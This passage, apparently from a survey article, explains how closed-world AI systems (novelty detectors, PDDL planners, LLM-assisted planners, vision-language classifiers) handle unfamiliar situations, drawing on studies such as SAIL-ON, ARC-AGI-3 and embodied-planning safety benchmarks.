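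These images are unusually difficult, because each had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet. With the same classifier, the best detector on this test accepted a share of novel images 3.8 times as high as the best detector on NINCO, another recent collection. The results therefore suggest that a detector would miss many species that look like the ones it knows, but they don't show that it would miss most leaves.

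### What if novelty is rare?

Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and a detector catches 95% of these but flags 30% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are novel and 9,900 are familiar. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones, so about 3% of its alarms are correct.

| Share of inputs that are novel | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
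| 50% | 4,750 | 1,500 | 76% |
| 1% | 95 | 2,970 | 3% |
| 0.4% | 38 | 2,988 | 1% |

The detector is the same in every row. The first row matches the equal mix that Garrepalli and colleagues used and that *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still uses. The last row matches the share of specimens with new labels in the Finnish lake data. AUROC does not depend on the mix, so a designer cannot tell from a good AUROC how many alarms will be false.

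If 1% of inputs are novel and a detector catches 95% of them, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of familiar inputs for half of its alarms to be correct. A stricter threshold usually means missing more novel inputs. At the 95% threshold in the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best classifier and detector would catch about 36 of the 100 novel inputs in a set of 10,000 and raise 495 false alarms, so about 7% of the alarms would be correct.

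At 3%, there are about 31 false alarms for every correct one, so checking them all is worthwhile only if missing a novelty is more than 31 times as bad as checking a false alarm. A biologist looking for an invasive species might accept this, since more than two-thirds of the specimens would still not need checking, but a car could not brake hard for 30% of the familiar objects it meets. Uber added its one-second braking delay to deal with such false alarms.

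In *Open Issues in Open World Learning* (2024), Scheirer writes that detecting novelty is "not inherently useful by itself". A system also has to distinguish novelty that requires a response from what he calls nuisance novelty. For a car, a bicycle with an unusual frame is new but hardly matters, while a Onewheel may move in a way the car does not predict. Scheirer also lists AUROC among the measures that have proved inadequate for open-world learning, because it measures only classification.

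### Near misses that break no rule

A system can also run into danger when every object it meets is familiar. Designers of safety-critical systems list the known hazards and require a safety margin around each one. For example, a car might have to stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. If it passes someone at 1.5 metres, a program can easily find the violation in the car's records. Dietterich calls this a near miss for a known hazard, and engineers can use it to correct the system before anyone gets hurt.

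He contrasts this with a case in which a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The jump leaves her 2.3 metres from the car, when she would have been half a metre away if she had kept walking. The car has kept the required distance, so its records show no problem. Execution monitoring would not help either if the car's plan was only to drive past without coming within 2 metres of anyone.

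To detect this kind of near miss, a program would have to estimate how close the car would have come if the pedestrian had not reacted. It could predict her path from her movements just before the jump and compare the resulting distance with the 2-metre rule. It would then report 0.5 metres instead of 2.3.

Whether a program reports a near miss depends on how it predicts people will move. Uber's software often predicted that the woman in Tempe would stand still or travel along the next lane. A program that used the same predictions to look for near misses could have concluded that a pedestrian in her position was never in danger. A program that assumed everyone keeps walking would instead report a near miss whenever someone stopped at the kerb, as most people do. Real near misses are rare, so most of its reports could be false.

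Dietterich lists these hypothetical hazards as a subject for future research. He points out that organisations with very good safety records treat near misses as symptoms of a fault they have not yet found, and that at present only people do this work. In his example, the pedestrian knows she had to jump, but the engineers may never find out unless she or a witness reports it.

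## How can a closed design be opened to new things?

A system that detects something unfamiliar can stop or call for help, but to continue its task it needs a way to represent the new thing and act on it. A planner might treat some missing facts as unknown instead of false, accept objects that turn up during the task, or get new rules from a language model. Some systems go further and try to revise their own models after an unannounced change.

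### Closing only part of the world

PDDL's abandoned `:open-world` flag treated every missing fact as unknown, which makes it hard for a planner to finish a task. If a robot has to bring every parcel in room B to room A and has no list of parcels, it can never conclude that it has reached the goal, because there might always be another parcel in B. It may also search the same room repeatedly, because it has no record that it already knows what is there.

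In the early 1990s, Keith Golden, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld were building a "softbot", a program that carried out tasks on UNIX computers. A user may want such a program to do something to every file in a directory, but nobody can list every file on a large computer network in advance. They faced two difficulties, according to an abstract in the 1994 conference section *Planning and Scheduling*: how a planner can determine what "every" covers, and when looking for information is redundant.

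*The XII Planner*, by Weld, Golden and Etzioni, describes a planner that drops the general closed-world assumption and uses closed-world reasoning only where local closed-world statements record that its information is complete. For example, a statement might record that the planner's list of PostScript documents in the directory `/tex` is complete. The planner can then conclude that any file missing from the list is not a PostScript document in `/tex`, but it can conclude nothing about other directories.

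In the parcel task, suppose the robot has searched room B, found only p1, and not yet visited C. The three approaches then give these answers:

| Question | Closed world | Open world | Local closed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is p1 in B? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is p2 in B? | No | Unknown | No |
| Is p2 in C? | No | Unknown | Unknown |

With the local statement, the robot can stop searching B and still has a reason to look in C. XII alternates between planning and acting, so it can plan a search, carry it out, and use the result in the rest of the plan. A hospital could use local statements in its allergy records too. After testing a patient for penicillin allergy, staff could mark the record as complete for penicillin and leave other drugs unknown.

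XII assumes that its information is correct. If a colleague carries another parcel into B after the search, the statement about B becomes false, and the robot will finish too early. The program therefore needs rules for withdrawing such statements as well as for adding them. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, 1997) presents a method for drawing closed-world conclusions and updating them. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) later gave a more general method that draws all the conclusions that follow, and no others, in a reasonable time. Neither method adds new predicates or actions, so a robot with no term for locks still cannot represent them.

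### Goals about objects nobody has found yet

A rescue robot has to start work before anyone knows how many people it will find. *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot that must carry supplies to the end of a hallway by a deadline. After it sets off, a human commander tells it that injured people may be in the rooms along the hallway and asks it to report where they are.

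The researchers rejected three simpler approaches. If the robot assumed a closed world, it would have to replan frequently and its plans would often be poor. It could not search everything first, because it would not know when it had finished. A plan with a branch for every possibility would be impractical, since nobody knows how many rooms or people to allow for.

Instead, they introduced the open-world quantified goal, which describes objects that the robot might find and what it should do about them. With simpler names than in the original, the rescue goal looks like this:

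```
(:open
  (forall ?r - room
    (sense ?p - person
      (searched ?p ?r)
      (and (injured ?p) (in-room ?p ?r))
      (:goal (reported ?p ?r) [100] - soft))))
```

The second and third lines specify that any room might contain people for the robot to detect. The `searched` condition becomes true once the robot has searched that room for people. The next line lets the planner assume, before the search, that a person is injured and in the room. The last line sets a reward of 100 for each report, and `soft` means that the planner may skip the report if it costs too much or takes too long.

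The underlying planner still needs a complete list of objects, so the system gives it placeholders. For each known room, the system creates a placeholder person, such as `person!1`, and adds the facts that this person is injured and in the room, along with the goal of reporting the person. The planner can then plan a trip into the room as if someone were there, but the plan ends with the search. After the search, the system deletes the placeholder's facts and goal, adds whatever the robot found, and plans again.

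The list of rooms can grow too. When the robot's sensors detect a doorway, the system adds a room to the planner's map, along with a point in the hallway outside it. With a similar goal, the robot in the parcel task could have looked for the unlisted third parcel in B instead of leaving it there.

In *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues describe a planner that starts with a closed world and opens the parts that might be worth examining. They call this method complementary to local closed-world reasoning, which XII uses to close parts of an open world once it has examined them.

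One experiment used a real robot in a hallway with three rooms, where coloured boxes stood in for people. The first room held a green box for an injured person, the second held a blue box for a healthy one, and the third was empty. The 16 runs varied the deadline, the action costs, the reward for reports, and whether reporting was optional or compulsory.

| Reporting injured people | Deadline of 100 time units | Deadline of 200 time units |
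|---|---|---|
| Optional, with a reward | Searched the first room, then went to the end | Searched all three rooms |
| Optional, with no reward | Searched no rooms | Searched no rooms |
| Compulsory | Searched the first room, then had no valid plan | Searched all three rooms |

Whenever the robot searched the first room, it reported the green box and never the blue one. The compulsory goal caused a problem when the deadline was short. At the second door, the system added a placeholder for an injured person, whom the robot had to report even though no such person existed. The robot no longer had time to do this and reach the end of the hallway, so the whole task became impossible. Making the goal optional solved this, although the planner then needed a reward to make it search.

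The researchers included action costs to show that the robot would be less likely to search when searching had a high cost, but the costs they used didn't change any of the outcomes. Planning usually took less than a second, and a test with ten doors was not significantly slower.

The planner also overestimates the value of searching, because it treats every unsearched room as if it contained an injured person. Suppose a search subtracts 40 points from a plan's score and a report adds 100. The planner calculates a gain of 60, so it sends the robot in. If only one room in ten contains an injured person, the average result is 0.1 × 100 − 40 = −30. The researchers describe a method that would use such probabilities, but they considered it impractical because somebody would have to supply the probabilities and the planner would have to compare many sets of goals. A rescue team might accept some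 wasted searches, but a delivery company probably would not.

This approach lets the robot add new individual objects, but not new types of object. The designer has already described people, rooms and injuries, and has told the robot to watch for doorways. If the robot came across a gas leak, nothing in its goal would make it report the leak.

### Asking a language model about an obstacle

A language model can supply general knowledge that the designer left out. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes COWP, a system that uses a language model to change a PDDL description while a robot is working but leaves the choice of actions to the planner.

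In their main example, a robot has to serve a glass of water and finds that the cup is dirty. The original description allows the robot to fill any empty cup it is holding, because the designer did not think about dirt. COWP deals with this in four steps:

1. Before each action, it asks the language model whether the action is suitable in the present situation. Here the model answers that a robot should not fill a dirty cup.
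2. It adds `(not (is_dirty ?c))` to the preconditions of `fill`, and adds the fact that this cup is dirty. The planner now finds no plan.
3. It asks the model about other objects in the room, such as whether a robot could fill a bowl with water. If the answer is yes, it extends `fill` to bowls.
4. The planner makes a new plan that uses the bowl. If several objects would do, the model chooses the most suitable one.

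This partly solves the qualification problem, because COWP adds a condition when it becomes relevant.

To test the system, the researchers asked 112 people online what might go wrong in 12 household tasks, such as setting a table or making coffee, and kept 1,085 of the answers. In their simulation, one of these situations had a 10% chance of arising with each action. Six volunteers judged whether the plans succeeded. All the methods with a language model used a version of GPT-3.

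| Method | Tasks completed | Situations handled |
|---|---|---|
| COWP | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| ProgPrompt (a language model writes a plan with checks) | 61.8% | 30.1% |
| Planner with a fixed store of extra facts | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| Inner Monologue (a language model plans with feedback) | 54.0% | 22.1% |
| Ordinary closed-world planner | 44.3% | 0% |
| Language model planning without feedback | 10.2% | 0% |

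The ordinary planner completed 44% of the tasks without handling any situation, probably because nothing went wrong in those runs. With a 10% chance of an obstacle at each action, a plan with eight actions has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of meeting none. The share of situations handled is therefore a better measure of openness than the share of tasks completed, and COWP failed to handle almost two-thirds of the situations.

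Many of these failures occurred because the robot had no way to fix the problem, not because it lacked knowledge. COWP did best at setting the table, where it handled about 70% of situations, because the robot could often replace a missing object with another. The robot could do nothing about a power cut or a dry tap. In another situation, the kitchen door was locked. COWP could add "the door is not locked" to an action's preconditions, and a language model can suggest using a key, but the robot had no routine for unlocking doors.

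Keeping the planner also protected the system from a bad language model. With the weakest version of GPT-3 tested, COWP still completed 52% of glass-washing tasks, while the three methods in which the model wrote the plan completed none. But this version often failed to recognise obstacles, so COWP would serve water in a dirty cup. Even with the best version, performance fell when the researchers replaced "suitable" in the questions with "possible" or "recommended". Newer models would probably answer more reliably, but they wouldn't give the robot new skills.

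In the simulation, the robot also received a description in words of what was wrong, so the simulation did not test whether a robot could notice a dirty cup. In a demonstration with a real robot, a camera system detected a knife, a fork and a spoon in the cup, and the robot brought a bowl instead.

A system can also ask a person when it lacks a fact. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose a plan for a household robot, then check the plan against safety rules written in logic. If the checker can prove that the plan is dangerous, for example because a metal pot is in a microwave, it sends the reason to the model, which revises the plan. The checker makes no closed-world assumption, so if a relevant fact is missing, it returns "unknown" and the system asks the user.

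In tests, the system took no hazardous actions and achieved 77.3% of the required goal conditions, more than any of the comparison systems. A language model drafted the safety rules from published documents, and a human expert checked each one, which produced 92 rules in two days. The checker can still miss dangers that its rules don't cover, so the absence of hazardous actions depends on how well the rules match the hazards in the tests.

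### Can a language model write the whole description?

Language models can solve some planning tasks directly, but they can also write PDDL files and leave the search to a planner. This lets people who don't know PDDL describe tasks in ordinary language. How well it works depends heavily on how much the model has to fill in.

The easiest case is translating a complete description of a problem into a planner's input. *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, by Saraiva and Kirste, tested two open language models on 2,550 tasks in three standard domains. The domain was already in the system, and each text followed a template, so the models only had to write the objects, initial state and goal. They added items through a program that rejected mistakes such as undeclared objects, rather than writing the whole file at once. Between 98% and 100% of the resulting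 problems matched the correct ones exactly, including problems with more than 300 items.

Translation is harder when people write freely. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by employees of a company that tests video games. Most of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain provided, and for those, the correct response was to explain why. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time.

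A typical error was to write a goal for a request that the domain could not express. In the parcel task, someone might ask for the heaviest parcel, although the files contain no weights. A model should answer that the domain has no way to compare weights. If it writes `(parcel-at p1 A)` instead, the robot will fetch a parcel that may be the lightest. Balyo and colleagues reduced such errors by listing in the prompt the reasons a goal might be impossible to express. Designers can also use a "cannot be expressed" answer to learn that the description lacks something the user cares about.

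In the most demanding test, the model has to work out the rules itself. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) gave their system a short description of each domain, without the preconditions or effects of its actions. The system had to write both PDDL files and could check them with a parser and a planner. The researchers then ran the resulting plans in a simulator whose rules the system had not seen. With the model DeepSeek v4 Flash, the system produced working plans for 95 of 106 tasks. The same model solved 79 when it wrote plans directly.

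In nine of the other cases, the planner found a plan that failed in the simulator. A separate step that translated plans for the simulator caused about 2% of correct plans to fail, so it may account for one or two of the nine. In a domain with coloured rings stacked on pegs, models often omitted the rule that a robot cannot remove a ring from under another one, and the planner then used this impossible move. The system also uses the language model to check each plan for such mistakes. When the researchers removed this check, success in the ring domain fell from 93% to 40%.

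### Why a valid file can describe the wrong task

A parser checks that the names, types and numbers of arguments in a PDDL file are correct. The planner and the validator also work only from the files, so none of these programs has access to what the user meant. Suppose a language model makes one of these mistakes in the problem file for the parcel task:

| Mistake | Parser | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
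| Writes `(parcel-at p2)` with no room | Rejects the file | Does not run | The model can correct it |
| Omits `(connected C B)` | Accepts the file | Finds no plan | The model may find the missing fact |
| Puts p2 in B instead of C | Accepts the file | Finds a six-step plan | The robot cannot pick up p2 |
| Omits p2 from the goal | Accepts the file | Finds a four-step plan | The robot leaves p2 in C |

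The last mistake, a missing goal, is the hardest to notice because the robot completes its plan without error. Execution monitoring would detect the wrong starting position when the robot failed to find p2 in B, but not the missing goal.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, found that unsolvable files are very common with small models that haven't been trained on examples. A parser accepted 76% of the files Llama 3.1-8B wrote, but the planner could solve about 10% of those. After training on examples, the parser accepted 86%, and the planner could solve 80% of those. Feedback from the planner then raised the share it could solve by less than a percentage point.

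In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the model leaves out a road that a truck needs, then adds it after the planner reports a failure. This works well if the road exists, but if it does not, the same feedback could lead the model to invent one, because that would make the task solvable. They tested only solvable tasks, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured the gap between passing every check and matching the intended task. The models received the domain file and wrote only the problem file. Each problem file had to pass checks by a parser, a planner, a validator and a language model acting as a critic. The researchers then compared it with a reference file written for the same task. The ranges below cover runs with and without a worked example in the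 prompt.

| Model | Simple tasks: same meaning as the reference | Tasks with numbers or durations: passed every check | Tasks with numbers or durations: matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93–100% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The figures in the last column come from a strict comparison, which counts two files as different even if they differ only in something that does not affect the task, such as an extra object that no plan needs. The low figures therefore do not mean that most of those files were wrong. For the simple tasks, the researchers had a better test that compared meaning, and both models did extremely well on it. They had no such test for the harder tasks, so the true error rate there is unknown.

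But some of the differences were real errors. In one task, a planetary rover had to collect a soil sample, report the result, and recharge as few times as possible. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote a file with the right goal but left out the instruction to minimise recharging. The file passed every check, including the critic's, even though a planner using it could return a plan with many unnecessary recharges.

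The researchers also checked by hand 24 decisions made by the critic, which again ran on GPT-4.1-mini. It was right in 13 cases, little better than chance. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. A stronger model would probably do better, but the researchers did not repeat this check with one. For now, it seems safer to show the user a plain-language version of the file and ask whether anything is missing, though the user may not notice an omission.

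A language model can fill gaps in a planner's description of its world before the robot starts, but the finished description is as closed as one written by hand. If someone locks a door an hour later, the system needs a way to revise the description, such as the one COWP uses.

### Adapting to a change that nobody announced

Researchers who build an adaptive system often choose its tests too, so they know roughly what will change. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to prevent this in its SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023. According to Holder and colleagues, ten teams built agents and six other teams designed the tests. The two groups were kept strictly separate, so the agents' designers did not know what the evaluators would change. The agents also had to work in several domains, so their designers could not tailor them to one domain.

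The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Other domains involved recognising images or human activities. The programme sorted novelties into eight types. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military domain.

| Type of novelty | What changes | Example in chess |
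|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act by choice | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others who act by choice | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | How those others behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relations between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | What happens when things affect each other | A piece that captures another also leaves the board |
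| Environment | Conditions that do not depend on particular things | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Series of changes that nobody directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

These changes call for different responses. A chess program can usually ignore an opponent who takes longer to move, so this change is close to what Scheirer calls nuisance novelty. But if captured pieces return, a program that keeps sacrificing its own pieces to capture the opponent's will unexpectedly face those captured pieces again later in the game.

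A trial began with a series of ordinary games or other tasks. At some point that the agent did not know in advance, the evaluators introduced a novelty and kept it in place for the remaining tasks. A strong baseline agent with no means of adapting went through the same trial. The evaluators then compared the two agents with two kinds of measure. The reaction score is

reaction = (new agent's performance after the change) / (baseline's performance before the change)

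and the improvement score is

improvement = (new agent's performance after) / (new agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after, while the new agent wins 60% after. The reaction score is 60/80 = 0.75, so the new agent wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. The improvement score is 60/(60 + 30) = 0.67, where 0.5 would mean the new agent wins as often as the baseline after the change.

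Either score alone can be misleading. If the change were so mild that the baseline still won 75% of its games, the new agent's reaction score would be 0.75, but its improvement score would be 60/135 = 0.44, and the baseline would have been the better choice. The evaluators also calculated both scores for the first tenth of the tasks after the change, and the improvement score for the last tenth, to distinguish agents that coped immediately from those that learned slowly.

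The evaluators measured detection separately. An agent got credit for a trial only if it reported a novelty after the change and raised no false alarm before it. They also counted how many tasks the agent took to detect the change.

Holder and colleagues report that how well agents adapted did not depend directly on how accurately they detected changes. Some agents did well because their method didn't rely on whatever had changed. For example, a chess program that works out each move from the current position may easily handle rooks and bishops in swapped places without detecting the swap, while one that relies on memorised openings will play worse. Neither score can distinguish this resilience from adaptation, since an agent that won 60% of its games both before and after the change would also score 0.75 and 0.67.

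Detection also uses time and computing power that an agent could spend on its task, so designers have to balance the two. Detection is also not always enough, as the example of the robot at the locked door showed.

The agents' designers also developed ways to describe a novelty, such as reporting that it concerned a relation between objects. These descriptions did not significantly improve adaptation. They may still help a human operator decide whether to intervene, but the programme's adaptation scores would not measure that benefit.

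Agents that could act had an advantage over systems that only recognised images or activities. A game-playing agent can get feedback by trying a move and seeing what happens. An image classifier can't learn the name of a new insect from more pictures of it, so somebody has to provide labels, and the classifier's designers have to decide how often it can request them.

The separation between teams made the tests more realistic but harder for other researchers to check, because the evaluators had to keep their novelties secret. Holder and colleagues still consider the separation essential. They also found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a novelty would be, partly because the difficulty depends on the agent. An agent might score 0.75 after one change and 0.5 after another because the second was harder, and a designer can't tell from a good average over known tests how the agent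 will cope with the next change.

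## Do general-purpose models escape the closed world?

The designers of an insect classifier or a parcel robot decide what it can represent. A general-purpose model learns from a large share of what people have written and photographed, rather than being given a short list of concepts. Dietterich holds that such a model can represent nearly everything its designers know. In his example, a model that has never seen a Onewheel should still have features that set the Onewheel apart from bicycles, skateboards and every other familiar object. The model could describe this new object, whereas the insect classifier had no way to describe a leaf.

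Dietterich expects these richer representations to help systems detect and diagnose novelties, though he warns that the models' knowledge may be unreliable. His claim doesn't cover what the designers don't know. A good model trained before COVID-19 might still have described the disease as an unusual pneumonia. Dealing with something new also takes more than describing it, so tests in which models have to act are better evidence.

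### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, players have to act to find out what each move does and what counts as winning. In PDDL terms, they get neither the domain file nor the goal. People can solve all of the games, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions they need.

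At first, language models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, gives ARC Prize's scores for two leading models of that spring, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores.

| Model | Result from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
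| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the highest score of any model in late July was still 30%. Less than six weeks later, GPT-6 scored almost perfectly. One version, GPT-6 Astra, needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

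While playing, Astra kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize also let it run programs, and it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. In effect, it wrote its own domain file, searched for a plan and monitored the execution.

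This is strong evidence that the best models can work out a closed description for themselves. Broad training alone was not enough, however. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test without interaction, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Developers also had several months to practise on the public games before September, so some of the improvement may reflect experience with this type of game, even though the scores come from a separate set.

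Scores also depended heavily on the software that connects a model to the game. Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Its best score rose to 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The change added at least 35 percentage points at every level of reasoning effort. A model may therefore be able to handle an unfamiliar task and still fail because its designers gave it too little memory.

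ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, and that the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Players also know from the start that they have something to work out. The parcel robot had no such warning when someone locked a door on its usual route. Astra could write new software when it needed a tool, but new software won't get a robot through a locked door if it has no arm that can turn a key.

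### Choosing from a list of names

Researchers have disagreed about whether models that connect images with text are open. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) presents text as the way to turn a closed image classifier into an open one, because users can then describe any category in words. But Ren, Li and colleagues found in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) that such models get worse as the list of categories grows, and concluded that they are "not truly open".

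Users can change a vision-language model's list of categories, but the model still has to choose from that list. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested six of these models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They showed each photograph once with all 1,000 category names and once with the correct name missing. The second time, every answer was wrong, because the models had no way to reject every name on the list.

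The researchers then checked whether low confidence could reveal these errors. When they set the threshold to keep 95% of the correct answers, about half of the answers that passed were wrong. To make 95% of the accepted answers correct, they had to reject almost nine-tenths of the correct ones, even with the best model. The test included more photographs whose correct name was missing from the list than correctly classified ones, so the share of wrong answers would be lower where unlisted objects are rare. Still, the models were often confident about objects that were not on the list.

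Listing every noun in the dictionary would probably not solve this. Miller and colleagues found that longer lists made the models worse both at naming objects and at recognising when the right name was missing. Each extra name is another chance for a wrong name to match the picture better than the right one.

They also added meaningless words such as "braxl" to the list and treated a match with one of these as "unknown". With 2,500 such words, one model, ImageBind, made fewer than half as many errors on photographs of objects whose names were missing from the list. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because it also matched some familiar objects with the meaningless words.

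Newer multimodal models, which take in pictures and write text, can answer in any words. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared the models' accuracy with and without a list of the 1,000 ImageNet names. When there was no list, a program matched each answer to the nearest ImageNet name. The researchers used corrected labels for 625 of the categories.

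| Model | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 77.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8% | 70.6% |

Two of the four models did better without the list. Even with it, models sometimes gave a name that was not on it, and earlier tests had marked these answers wrong. When Kisel and colleagues matched them to the nearest listed name instead, LLaVA-OneVision's score rose from 52.8% to 62.8%. These models can therefore answer outside the list, sometimes even when their instructions forbid it, and part of the closed-world restriction comes from the test. About 4% of the photographs showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories, and the researchers counted every answer to these as correct, so the scores don't measure how often a model would have recognised that no name fitted.

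Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When No Answer Is Correct* by removing the correct answer from multiple-choice questions about videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had answered 72% of the original questions correctly, chose "none of the above" 60.6% of the time when that was an option. When the researchers neither offered that option nor mentioned that the correct answer might be missing, the model detected the problem only 1.4% of the time. GPT-4o's figures were 31% and 1%.

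The figures are very low partly because the models were following instructions to pick one of the options, as many people would. But a designer who asks a model to choose among 54 insects gives it the same kind of instruction. Adding "none of these" to the list is easy and helps, but it does not fully solve the problem. Asking the model to check each option against the video also raised the share of missing answers that Qwen3-VL detected, from 17% to 48% when "none of the above" was available, but only from 0.7% to 4.4% when it was not.

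Wang and colleagues also found that showing models more frames of each video made them more accurate on ordinary questions but less likely to notice a missing answer, so better perception alone may not solve the problem. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o and may do better. The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show whether they do, because those games don't test whether a model will question its instructions.

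### Recognising danger and avoiding it

A model may have information about a danger and still produce a plan that ignores it. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with PDDL tasks for robots. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. It can do this by leaving the knife on the table or, with a few more actions, by putting it in a drawer. The model's input includes the fact `child_near(table)` but not the rule that marks the first plan as dangerous. A program then checks the model's plan against that rule.

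The researchers created 12,279 tasks and tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder ones. These are the five that most often achieved the goal:

| Model | Plans that achieved the goal | Share of those plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | about 72% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | over 90% | about 74% |
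| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 90% | 48.2% |

All five could explain why a knife near a child is dangerous, so they almost certainly had the relevant knowledge, and the file contained the fact they needed. Their failures resemble those of the Waymo cars that recognised a school bus, stopped for it and then drove on. In both cases, the system could represent the danger but did not give it enough weight.

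Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model avoided danger, whether or not its plan would work. The largest of 18 open models had more than 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. The share of tasks with a workable plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share in which the model avoided danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. A model's overall safety score was roughly the product of these two shares. A model that found workable plans for half of the tasks and avoided danger in half would score about 25%. If it found a workable plan every time, its score would double to about 50%, even though it would avoid danger no more often than before.

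The rates of dangerous plans are high partly because the researchers picked tasks that had proved difficult for a panel of seven models. The results date from November 2025, when three commercial reasoning models, GPT-5 and the two Geminis, already avoided danger in 71% to 81% of the tasks, so their successors may do considerably better. The researchers could not determine which part of those models' training made the difference.

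Real surroundings could make the problem worse, because they contain many things that have nothing to do with the task. To test this, the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks. GPT-5-mini still found a workable plan almost every time, but its safety score fell by 23 percentage points. The designer of a closed system leaves out such distractions in advance, but a general-purpose model has to filter them out itself, and it may also filter out something that matters for safety, such as the child.

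### Three degrees of openness

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong open-world learning. Cohen explains in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* that a weak system can detect an unexpected event, a semi-strong one can characterise it, and a strong one can adapt to it in real time. If a self-driving car met a chicken on a city street, a weak system would detect something unexpected ahead. A semi-strong system would recognise it as an animal that might run in any direction, and a strong one would also slow down or steer around it in time.

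Kejriwal and colleagues argue that a fully developed system should also be antifragile, meaning that it gets better at handling trouble after experiencing it, as the immune system does. Holder and colleagues add that the system must adapt by itself. If a car company collects failures from its fleet, retrains the software and sends out an update, the cars don't meet this requirement, because they improved through their developers' work.

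By these definitions, the strongest models of late 2026 show strong open-world learning in one setting, ARC-AGI-3, where they work out unfamiliar rules and act on them during the game without help from their developers. They also meet the semi-strong standard there, since Astra wrote down the rules in a form ARC Prize could read. It is unclear whether they are antifragile, because a high score doesn't show that playing one game makes a model better at the next.

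It is less clear that general-purpose models meet even the weak standard elsewhere. The older models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never noticed a missing answer without a hint. A model can be very good at exploring a situation it knows to be new and still fail to notice when a familiar one has changed, so reaching a higher degree does not guarantee detection, the lowest of the three. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme likewise found no direct link between detecting changes and adapting to them.

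A better test would change the rules partway through an ordinary task without telling the model, as SAIL-ON's evaluators did. Holder and colleagues report that people still outperformed AI agents when evaluators changed the physics of Angry Birds, but those agents came before the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3. Mayank Kejriwal told Cohen that DARPA's practice of separating developers from evaluators is still not widespread or strict enough. He wants tests to work like blind clinical trials.

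### Does narrow training stay narrow?

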